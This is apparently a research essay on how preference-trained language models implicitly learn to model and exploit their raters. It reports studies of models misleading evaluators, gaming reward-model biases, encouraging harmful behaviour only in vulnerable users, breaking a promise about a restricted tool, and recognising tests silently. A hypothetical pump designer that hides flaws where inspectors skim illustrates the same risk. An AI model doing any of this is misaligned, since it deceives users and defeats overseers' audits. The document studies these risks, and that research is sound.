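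There is strong evidence that raters can pay attention without checking facts. Crowdworkers who caught almost every off-topic answer still missed most of the factual errors that researchers found, especially in assertive answers.

There is moderate evidence that raters read selectively, because two different ways of recording what they read gave consistent results. There is also moderate evidence that expertise doesn't stop people from relying on length, or on something correlated with it. The experiment with lawyers changed the length directly, which is a strength, but only 12 people took part and the longer documents may have been more useful.

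The evidence that lack of time causes these biases is weak. The studies that recorded time let people choose how much to spend, and the lawyers were quick without a tight deadline. Raters often complain of too little time, and this probably has some effect, but the idea that strain changes their preferences is untested.

There is no evidence that the size of a group's bias shows how careful or knowledgeable its members are. The experienced lawyers, judging documents in their own field, chose the longer one about two-thirds of the time, while Arena's anonymous voters choose an answer that is one standard deviation longer 56% of the time. If these figures measured skill, the lawyers would rank below the Arena voters.

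## How a policy that exploits raters comes to model them

A policy that keeps giving the long, wrong answer about New York may have learned that raters won't check a map, or only that long answers score well. Either way, a policy trained to the optimum contains information about its raters that can be extracted exactly.

### Recovering raters' preferences from a policy

The formula for how training amplifies a small lead also works in reverse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best policy, for which the probability of answer y to prompt x is

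π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

As before, π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is very hard to calculate because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of answer B from that of answer A:

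r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β · [ log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − log( π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ) ]

In the example about Rome, the starting model gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, and training with β at 0.5 raised this to 58%. The logarithm of 0.58/0.20 is 1.06. The right answer fell from 80% to 42%, and the logarithm of 0.42/0.80 is −0.64. The difference between the two logarithms is 1.70, and multiplying it by β gives 0.85. The Bradley-Terry formula converts 0.85 back into 70%, the share of the raters' votes that went to the wrong answer. Someone with both models and β could therefore work out how the raters voted without seeing any ratings.

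The policy implicitly models the rater in the exact sense that the raters' tendencies, as the reward model learned them, can be calculated from the policy and its starting model together. The starting model is essential because a policy that writes long answers 90% of the time is no evidence that raters prefer long answers if the starting model did the same.

The calculation can't recover Z(x), so it doesn't show how high the scores for a prompt were overall. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the policy would be the same whether raters had thought both answers about Rome superb or both dreadful. The ratings don't contain this information either, because votes depend only on differences in score. An observer who doesn't know β can recover only the relative sizes of leads, for example that structure earned more than twice the lead that length did.

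Real training also stops short of the optimum. Direct preference optimization uses the log-ratio in the formula as an answer's score, which makes the policy an implicit reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared such policies with ordinary reward models built from the same six language models and trained on the same data. The policies usually ranked paraphrased or translated answers less accurately, though they did about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The paper attributes the weakness to the policies' reliance on particular words, because raising one answer's score can leave the score of another answer with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. A preference recovered from a policy may therefore include a preference for certain wordings that no rater shared.

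A policy can also learn things that never appear in what it writes. Razin and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of routes through a network of points, where the preferred route visited every point once and returned to the start. The model's implicit scores were higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, yet it couldn't write a single correct route. To find what a policy learned about raters, researchers should therefore compare the probabilities it gives to chosen answers as well as read the answers it writes.

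Even a perfect calculation would recover only the reward model's scores, including anything it inherited from pretraining, and not the raters' reasons.

### The thermostat objection

One might object that this definition counts too many things as models. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and an engineer could use a record of when it switched the heating on to work out how well the room holds heat. Yet the thermostat contains only a sensor and a switch. The record is informative because the room's heat loss affects when the heating comes on. Similarly, ratings shaped the policy's probabilities, so an outsider can infer the raters' tendencies from those probabilities even if nothing inside the policy represents the raters.

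The objection succeeds against the formula alone, since the observer does the calculation and the policy never has to. Whether a policy contains anything more depends on how it behaves when the circumstances change. Rater models come in at least three grades:

| Grade | Behaviour in the question about Rome | Evidence that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed habit | Writes the long answer for everyone | Training changes the answers, but details about the user or rater don't |
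| Response to the person | Writes the long answer only for people who seem unlikely to check | Changing the description of the person changes the answer to the same question |
| Explicit representation | Uses the information that raters rarely check, even in unfamiliar situations | New information about the evaluator, or an edit to the internal state that represents the evaluator, changes behaviour that training never rewarded |

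### Programs fitted to simple tests

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the best-known attempt to show that ordinary training produces answers that exploit raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each, which are now small and old, and asked people to judge the models' output from before and after RLHF.

One model answered two-option questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had 3 minutes to decide which option was right. The other model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

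For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In all three settings, people approved the output more often after training, but the share of correct output barely changed.

| | Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
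| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Mistaken judgments, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong output accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong before and after training, so the rise in false positives doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. The evaluators didn't try less hard, either. They used the full 3 minutes on reading questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540). When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the wrong output misled people far less often.

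The programming experiment shows most clearly how a policy can come to fit its raters. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people evaluated them. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and based on the pilot, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest. The correlation between this reward and people's judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's judgments and another's. The two easy tests predicted people's judgments better than the program's actual correctness did, which had a correlation of only 0.49.

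After training, wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first one. One program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. Someone who had only these programs and the full set of tests could infer that the evaluators tried a few ordinary inputs, left out the extreme ones, and accepted a program that handled the ordinary ones.

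Not every change in the programs reflects the evaluators' tastes. The wrong programs also became harder to read, but the reward took no account of readability, so nothing in training discouraged tangled code.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests. It could have succeeded without doing so, because a program that handles simple inputs will pass simple tests whoever writes them. The researchers had studied the evaluators and built what they found into the reward, so the policy only had to fit that reward. Another of their results is at least consistent with a fixed habit. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, had almost perfectly detected flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. The thermostat objection therefore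 applies in full, and a fixed habit is even simpler than a thermostat because it doesn't depend on a reading.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) re-examined the reading experiments and found serious faults. The training code had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never received the passage. When the critics repeated the training, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

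They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. With the new model but shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story. Wen's team replied that they had withheld information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

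The critics tested only the reward based on Arena votes and didn't repeat the human study. People did accept more wrong answers from Wen's trained models, so the finding that better arguments fool people who have 3 minutes to judge still holds. But the reading experiments are poor evidence that RLHF produces such arguments when the model could find the right answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so the policy learned to satisfy what was in effect a rater who hadn't read it. When the judge could check the answers, training made them more accurate.

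The programming result has had less scrutiny. The critics found that the experiment's code had cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suspect this limit encouraged dense programs, which would be another reason the programs became harder to read.

### Answers that depend on the user

A fixed habit has to suit raters on average, so a policy that can tell people apart may earn more. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. (Micah Carroll, who co-led this work, also advised the critics of Wen's experiment, and they don't dispute that training on feedback can reward misleading answers.)

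In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users who were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most of the users rewarded sound advice, while a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and still gave the others appropriate advice. It also responded in opposite ways to two conversations that differed only in how the user's character was described, which a fixed habit can't explain.

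Such a small group can matter because the formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes the description of the user. Once the policy can tell the two groups apart, ratings from the other 98% do little to protect the minority. Williams and colleagues used a different training algorithm, but the incentive is the same. Tests that average over many kinds of prompt can miss the effect. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as before training.

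No real people took part in this study. Another language model wrote the users' descriptions and made the vulnerable users seem gullible or dependent, although the result reportedly holds without such an obvious clue. Real conversations may contain fainter signs of which users will reward which responses.

A policy also has less information about paid raters than about users who rate its answers. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works across annotators as a group. The main exception is an annotator who both holds the conversation and rates it. The same is true of a user who presses thumbs-up in a chatbot, because everything they have typed is evidence about the person giving the rating. Sycophancy is also a response to the individual user, because it follows the beliefs they have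 stated, even when somebody else does the rating.

The thermostat objection still has some force, since a thermostat also responds to its surroundings. A policy that has only learned to react to certain phrases resembles a thermostat with a more elaborate sensor. To tell whether a policy also models its raters, researchers have to examine what happens inside it between reading the phrases and writing the answer.

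### What models represent about their users

Published probes have predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's internal activity with more than 90% accuracy. This seemed to show that the chatbot forms a picture of the person it is talking to. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of that accuracy is available without the chatbot. He trained simple classifiers on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations:

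| Attribute | Wording alone | Best published probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 97% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% |

Language models had written these conversations by playing different users, and their word choice revealed nearly everything about the users they played. Garg's result means that the probes' accuracy can't establish that chatbots have a picture of their users, though they may still have one.

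Editing the model's picture of the user gives better evidence. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran two copies of the same language model. The first copy read a conversation, while the second saw only a multiple-choice question about an attribute of the user, such as gender or level of education. A small link compressed the first copy's internal activity into 128 numbers, then added them to the second copy's activity. The researchers trained only this link, until the second copy answered as the model would have after reading the conversation.

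They could then change what the model inferred. For example, to make it treat a user as a woman instead of a man, they calculated how the 128 numbers differed on average between the two groups and added that difference to the model's activity. In Llama-3.1-8B, such edits flipped 78% of answers about the targeted attribute. The same technique applied to the uncompressed activity flipped 21%, and a random change flipped 13%.

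The edits were less precise than the 78% suggests, because they also flipped an average of 37% of answers about other attributes. The researchers had also trained the link on questions of this kind. The edits' effects on other behaviour are more convincing. Editing the inferred user changed which film the model recommended, and editing the user's inferred intentions changed whether it refused the same harmful request. Garg's objection doesn't apply to these results, because the wording didn't change.

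*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) applies a related technique to expertise. It takes a model's average activity on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracts the average on sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." The paper reports causal evidence that the resulting direction represents how competent the user seems. A policy with such a representation could use it to treat novices and experts differently, but this evidence doesn't show that ratings have taught a policy to exploit novices.

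Being able to edit an internal state isn't enough to answer the thermostat objection, because warming a thermostat's sensor with a hand also changes what it does while the room stays the same. But the thermostat's state only switches the heating, while the inferred user in Holmov's experiments affects film recommendations, refusals and answers to direct questions. The inferred user therefore works more like a stored description that many processes can draw on.

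### What models represent about their graders

A user's gender or expertise differs from what an evaluator rewards. The closest test of whether a model can use information about an evaluator began with a 2025 Anthropic auditing study, in which four teams investigated a model trained to exploit biases in reward models. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt that model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it.

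Researchers first trained a language model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate even when it doesn't suit the dish. They then trained the model to prefer answers that exploited these biases, but removed every example they could find that involved five of them. After this training, the model exploited those five more often too, although it had read about them without being rewarded for acting on them.

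A habit of adding chocolate can't explain why the model also began doing something else the documents described. The model must have learned something closer to "do what reward models are said to prefer." The researchers also found an internal feature that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read documents about the biases. However, the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, so it didn't represent only reward models.

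In another test, the model read a news article that revealed a new reward-model preference. It showed only a slight tendency to act on that preference, which was hard to distinguish from chance. In the original model, built on Claude Haiku, the equivalent effect grew by 11 percentage points over training. Sheshadri and colleagues also often instructed the model to maximise its reward when they produced their training examples. So the experiment shows that a model can use a description of its evaluator, but not that ordinary ratings would lead a model to form one.

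Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for the same ability in models that nobody had trained to exploit a grader's biases. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, further trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. In one set, automatic graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses the two preferences. Both copies read equally often about both styles, so merely mentioning a style shouldn't produce a difference between them. The measure is

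grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader wants them − share when the grader wants loops

If the two shares were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that sided with the other authority would have a negative gap.

The researchers applied this test to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow between the early and late stages. The average gap stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities. To check the method, the researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to exploit its scoring. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

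The effect extended to honesty. In one coding test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then turned out to need it to finish the task. The documents' claims about what graders reward had a much larger effect on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did.

The comparison with a thermostat breaks down here, because a thermostat can't read a forecast of a cold night and turn the heating on early. These models read about what graders reward and changed how they wrote code, without being shown the change or rewarded for it. Even if the documents only adjusted a setting for "what the grader wants", that setting is already a simple representation of an evaluator, since a written description can change it and it then guides behaviour on new tasks.

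Those graders were automatic, but this report is mostly about human raters. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* compares the two in Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts, in which a script would verify the answer in one version and a human would evaluate it in the other. They then steered the model using the difference in its internal activity between the two versions. Steering toward the human evaluator made answers warmer. It also increased sycophancy on three benchmarks, though in early tests that the researchers trust less. On competition mathematics, strong steering in that direction sometimes led the model to write friendly prose without committing to an answer.

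This looks like a stored generalisation about what people reward, but the prompts varied both the grader and the criterion. The script checked whether an answer was correct, while the human judged its overall quality. A commenter separated the two differences and found that the steering direction mixed them, with slightly more coming from the criterion. The difference between graders alone still changed how far the model put a stated scoring rule ahead of the quality of its answer. The commenter didn't repeat the sycophancy tests. The researchers think a broader change of persona fits their results better than a prediction about rewards.

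Models also show signs of recognising that someone is testing them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that such signs rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late stages of one reinforcement learning run. In one case, the model wrote that it might be "double checked later." Models don't always put this recognition in writing. Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, describes a method that translates internal activity into text. An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used it to find cases in which the model had registered an evaluation without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite a similar finding for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

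A policy can register that a grader exists, and even what it rewards, without having a model of how a person judges. None of these experiments tested whether a policy represents raters as short of time, inattentive or unable to check a claim. Researchers could test this by adapting the method that Højmark and colleagues used. They could train one copy of a policy on documents reporting that raters look up every factual claim, and another on documents reporting that they hardly ever do. Both sets would state that users want accurate answers. If only the copy that had read about raters who rarely check kept giving the long answer about New York, the policy would have an explicit model of whether raters check. If both copies gave that answer equally often, a habit would be enough to explain it.

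## What a system kept from human data could learn from its ratings

The policies in those experiments had learned from human writing before anyone rated their answers, so it is hard to tell how much of what they represent about people came from raters. It would be easier to tell with a system that had never processed human text. Some safety researchers want to build such systems for other reasons.

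In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for more effort on safe AI that works without models of people. Their term "human models" includes any model of how people evaluate things, such as one that accurately predicts whether people would approve of a described outcome. A reward model trained on ratings is very close to that example. By this definition, a system trained on human scores depends on a human model even if it was never trained on text.

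Manipulation is the part of their case most relevant to ratings. A system that hides its activity, breaks into a secure computer or misleads its operators has to anticipate what people will overlook, which is much easier with a good model of human psychology. It can learn some of that psychology from raters' biases.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that audits become less reliable once a system learns what inspectors miss. Suppose half of a system's designs are sound, and inspectors approve 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. An approved design is then sound 82% of the time. If the system learns to get 80% of its flawed designs approved, that falls to 53%. The inspectors are as careful as before, but their approval is now weak evidence that a design is sound. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so a high mark no longer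 shows how much the student knows.

They admit that human models are hard to do without. People often can't write down everything they want from a system, and learning from human judgments is one way around that.

### The case for human oversight

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disagreed with the essay in a written comment and discussed it with Garrabrant in 2021. Shah argues that each bit of information about what people want halves the number of ways a system might behave. A very useful system needs many of these bits, and a system that has them understands people well. In his view, developers could settle for a less useful system only if they coordinated worldwide or if one of them was far ahead of the rest.

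Shah also values oversight of how a system reaches its answers, because bad reasoning can produce good results for a while. Such oversight teaches the system about its overseers, which Shah accepted in the conversation, though he started from the view that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on the task rather than the source of the feedback. He guessed, as an illustration, that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only 1% to a sales system, which has to know about people anyway. He expects good oversight to prevent manipulation despite what the system learns.

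Garrabrant is more pessimistic about oversight. He thinks researchers might eventually be able to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people. It seems much harder to him to tell whether a system that reasons about people is helping or manipulating them, so he would like to keep some systems from reasoning about people at all. Shah grants that this could be safer for systems somewhat more capable than humans. He finds it more frightening for far more capable ones, since a physics system with its own goals might have reason to study people and could learn about them quickly.

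They disagree less about what to do next. Shah would also rather steer AI toward physics and engineering than toward sales and marketing, and Garrabrant wants researchers to investigate the approach but is not confident that it will work. Neither estimated how much a system could learn from human scores alone.

### How many votes reveal a bias

Imagine a system that designs water pumps and has learned in a simulator of pipes and fluids, without ever processing human text, images or speech. For each request, it produces two design files of drawings and performance curves, and an engineer picks the one that seems better. Suppose the engineers favour longer files as strongly as Arena's voters favour longer answers, though nobody has measured this.

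Let z be the difference in length between the two files, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let γ be its coefficient in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the engineers choose the first file with probability p, one comparison adds p(1 − p)z² to the precision of an estimate of γ. When votes are close to an even split, this averages 1/4. After n comparisons the precision is n/4, and the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error, is 1 divided by the square root of that:

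standard error = 2 / √n

The bias is three standard errors from zero when γ = 6/√n, or

n = (6 / γ)²

Hsieh, Bloch and Larsen (1998), in *A Simple Method of Sample Size Calculation for Linear and Logistic Regression*, give a general version of this formula for planning medical studies. According to their version, an analyst using the conventional 5% threshold would have about an 85% chance of detecting the bias with this many comparisons. They also checked the formula on simulated data. For a 95% chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.405, the formula gave a sample size of 317, and the test detected the coefficient in 95.0% of 1,000 simulations.

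With Arena's coefficients, the formula gives these totals:

| Feature | Coefficient | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.2381 | 640 |
| Headers | 0.0290 | 43,000 |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 89,000 |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | 198,000 |

A few engineers could produce 640 comparisons in a week or two. The other totals are large but obtainable. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboard, includes an example that uses a public dataset of about 140,000 votes, enough for every feature in the table except bold text.

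These totals are minimums, because the formula assumes that votes are balanced, independent and free of ties. If one file is usually much better and wins 80% of the time, each vote provides less information about length, and the required total rises from 640 to about 1,000. Repeated votes by one engineer also provide less information than the same number of votes by different people.

The formula also assumes that the features vary independently, but Arena's don't. When LMSYS left length out of its analysis, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, but adding length reduced it to 0.031. A system that tracked lists but not length could detect a preference for lists after about 2,900 comparisons, but most of that apparent preference would be for length. Hsieh and colleagues adjust for such overlap by dividing the number of comparisons required by 1 − R², where R² is the share of a feature's variation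 that the other features explain. If the other features explained half the variation in headers, the 43,000 comparisons needed for headers would double.

In 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, Sharma and colleagues could separate the effects of most of their features. They could not cleanly separate the effect of agreeing with views the user had stated from that of agreeing with views the user had only implied, so they call their individual estimates for these two potentially unreliable.

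A single coefficient can also misrepresent a preference that isn't linear. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that wrongly assuming linear preferences can seriously distort what an analyst learns about evaluators, including which criteria matter most to them. In the French arena's votes, for example, extra words helped short answers much more than long ones, so a straight line fits badly.

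Training may not pick up a bias at the point where a statistician could. It adjusts a policy after every batch of scores, so the policy can begin to drift toward longer files well before 640 votes, or noise can push it toward shorter ones. A policy that happens to write pairs with twice the usual spread in length would need only a quarter as many votes, and a perfectly consistent signal takes fewer still. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about 100 planted pairs were enough to give a reward model a clear preference for lists.

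### From a regularity to an evaluator

After several hundred votes, the pump system could have learned that longer files score higher. It would need only the files and their scores to learn this. The rule corresponds to a fixed habit, the lowest of the three grades of rater model described earlier, and includes no idea of a reader. A system that had learned only this rule would add pages even if a computer program with unlimited patience took over the scoring.

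If evaluators have limited time, a flaw in the twelfth drawing should also lose a design fewer votes than the same flaw in the second, and adding pages before a flaw should reduce the votes lost to it. To test this, a system needs to know which designs are flawed. The pump system can't learn that from scores alone, but it can from its simulator. By comparing votes with simulated performance, it could locate the engineers' mistakes, provided that it also assumes they want pumps that work. Technical skill alone would thus give it a record of which answer was right, which analysts of Arena votes usually lack.

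It would also need more votes. If a flaw's position has a quarter of the effect that length has, detecting it takes 16 times as many comparisons, or about 10,000. And a program that read only the first ten pages of every file would leave much the same pattern as a hurried engineer. The training code that Wen and colleagues used similarly cut off most of each passage.

Changes over time would help distinguish the two, because a program that always stops at page ten doesn't get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows individual crowdworkers through CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 people labelled 10,000 small images with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got sharply worse. Another improved at the start, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers picked these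 workers because their accuracy changed distinctly, so the examples show that such drift happens but not how often.

Drift can be detected from the labels even when nobody knows the right answers. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured how many times in a row each of three annotators gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, and the trend was clear for two of the three annotators. Agreement between annotators also fell most steeply in those last batches. The paper attributes the longer runs to fatigue.

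To use such patterns, a system needs the scores in the order raters gave them, ideally with times. The common practice of shuffling scores before training removes most of this information. With that information, the pump system could infer that its evaluator, like some physical sensors, becomes less reliable with use and recovers after a break.

To learn how raters differ, a system needs another kind of record. Suppose the longer file wins 60% of the time. Every engineer might choose it 60% of the time, or half of them might choose it 80% of the time and the rest 40%. A system can't distinguish these cases unless it knows which votes came from the same engineer. If it does, it can check how often two votes by one engineer both went to the longer file or both to the shorter one. That should happen 52% of the time if all the engineers are alike and 60% if there are two groups. About 350 such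 pairs would separate these rates by three standard errors.

Datasets differ in whether they allow this. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, at first contained only the average of five annotators' scores and now includes the individual ones. Individual scores reveal more about the raters and let developers represent several tastes instead of one average, which is fairer to people with unusual preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that most research on annotator bias concerns lasting differences between people, and that less of it examines changes within one person over time.

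### From an evaluator to a human being

Even if a system had inferred that its scores came from several evaluators who each get tired, it would know little about human beings. It would have no reason to expect an engineer who found a hidden flaw to get angry, warn colleagues or shut the system down. The scores would contain no information about those reactions unless they had already happened and changed the scores.

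The votes also contain little information. A vote between two files carries at most one bit, so 140,000 votes hold at most 17.5 kilobytes, about as much as 3,000 words of plain text. Much of that reflects how good the pumps are rather than how the engineers judge them.

The system would remain uncertain even about the engineers' goals. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah discusses an attempt to learn people's goals and shortcomings at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that this can't succeed without outside assumptions, and the system couldn't get any about minds from a pump simulator.

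The requests might reveal more than the votes. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract tasks carry some information about the people who set them. Noise limits on the pumps would reflect what people can hear, handle sizes would reflect the size of a hand, and demand for water would rise each morning. Keeping text out of the training data would not remove any of this information.

However, a system can exploit human beings without understanding them. To put a pump's weakest part in the twelfth drawing, it only has to learn that flaws there lower its scores very little. Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about audits therefore applies to the pump system after perhaps 10,000 comparisons. Their concern about hacking, concealment and persuasion is less pressing, because those require information that scores don't contain. That second concern would apply once the system had another source of information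 about people, such as conversations with its operators.

### If the model has already read about people

Chatbots have learned from vast amounts of human writing, so ratings add little to what they know about people in general. A chatbot doesn't need votes to represent the fact that people get tired or skip the end of a long document.

Researchers already use this knowledge to interpret ratings. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) gives GPT-4o a prompt, two answers and an annotator's choice, then asks it to infer what the annotator was responding to. For each of five areas, GPT-4o picks one of five options, such as clarity or conciseness for style. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses language models to turn a set of votes into written principles that people can inspect for bias. The inferred reasons may be wrong, but a pump system with no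 knowledge of people couldn't propose them.

Prior knowledge also makes each vote more informative. A pretrained model could already represent a thousand kinds of reader, so it would need only about ten bits of evidence to pick out the hurried one. A system without that knowledge would need far more evidence, because it would have to build the idea of a hurried reader from nothing.

The reply is therefore a weak reason to ignore what a system could learn from ratings. Books and websites describe people in general, while ratings show which mistakes these particular raters make, and training on them rewards the policy for exploiting those mistakes. The reply is a better objection to cleaning up a chatbot's ratings to keep it ignorant of people, because the chatbot would still have everything it learned in pretraining. Removing traces of the raters could limit what a system like the pump designer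 knows, but in a chatbot it could at most limit what the training rewards.

### Ways to remove the trace

The most thorough option is to replace the raters with the simulator, which would score each pump for flow, energy use and wear. The system then learns nothing about what engineers pay attention to. It still receives any information about people in the requests, and its scores still reflect the developers' decisions about what to measure. If nobody writes a test for how easily a mechanic can replace a seal, the system isn't rewarded for making that easy, which is the drawback Shah warns about.

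A little information about human judgment can also enter through the developers. If they inspect the designs, reject a system that produced strange ones and train another, they favour systems whose designs look good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure real but weaker than that of training directly on human judgments. Choosing the best of 16 versions conveys at most four bits, which supports their view. An engineer's inspection of the finished pump would still be a fairly independent check.

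**Style-matched pairs.** Developers could show raters only pairs of answers with equal length and similar format. This would hide any preference for length, but it wouldn't make raters check more carefully. If every answer were a 12-page file, a system could still learn from the votes that raters miss flaws on the last page.

It is also hard to match answers on one feature without changing another. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) found that telling a chatbot to be concise made it seem significantly less expert. Attempts to restore the impression of expertise only partly worked and often made the answers less concise. Raters who compare a shortened answer with one that was short to begin with may therefore be responding to apparent expertise, and their votes would add that preference to the training data.

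**Style-controlled scores.** Developers could instead leave the pairs unchanged, estimate γ and subtract its effect from the scores. This removes only the average effect of each feature they measured. In Scale AI's rankings, controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. A company that hadn't recorded loading times would have left that effect in its scores. Omitting a feature can also inflate the coefficients of others. When Chen and colleagues dropped length and formatting from their analysis, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.0285 to 0.0419.

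Subtracting an average also leaves the differences between people. If half the engineers have a length coefficient of 0.44 and the other half 0.04, subtracting the average of 0.24 leaves the first group at 0.20, still favoring long files, and the second at -0.20, now favoring short ones. Pooled scores would show no preference for length, but a system that knew who cast each vote could still distinguish the groups and tailor its files to each group. A policy trained on corrected scores may also pick up a different bias instead, as the earlier experiments with length penalties showed.

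The engineers who rate the drawings could have more time and their own simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists similar remedies for common errors in preference data, such as fact-checking and expert labels where raters prefer fluent wrong answers, and calibration tasks and regular audits where their standards drift. These remedies address the raters' weakness directly. A flaw in the twelfth drawing would then lose votes, so the system would gain less by putting it there.

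Better checking reduces a bias but may not remove it. Cutting the preference for length to a third of its size would multiply the votes needed to detect it by nine, from 640 to about 5,700, so a system could still discover it, but later. The checking tools would also miss some errors, and every engineer who relied on the same simulator would miss the same ones.

Developers might also drop unreliable raters, but that changes whose preferences the system learns. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

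Giving raters time and tools is the only one of the four methods that may increase the total information about people in the scores. More of each vote would reflect what the engineers want from a pump, and less would reflect what they failed to notice. A system can build a better pump if it knows that engineers want a seal they can replace in ten minutes, whereas knowing that they never reach the twelfth drawing mainly helps it get a bad pump approved. Even so, someone who shares Garrabrant's doubts about oversight might still object to a system that knows so much about its evaluators' wishes.
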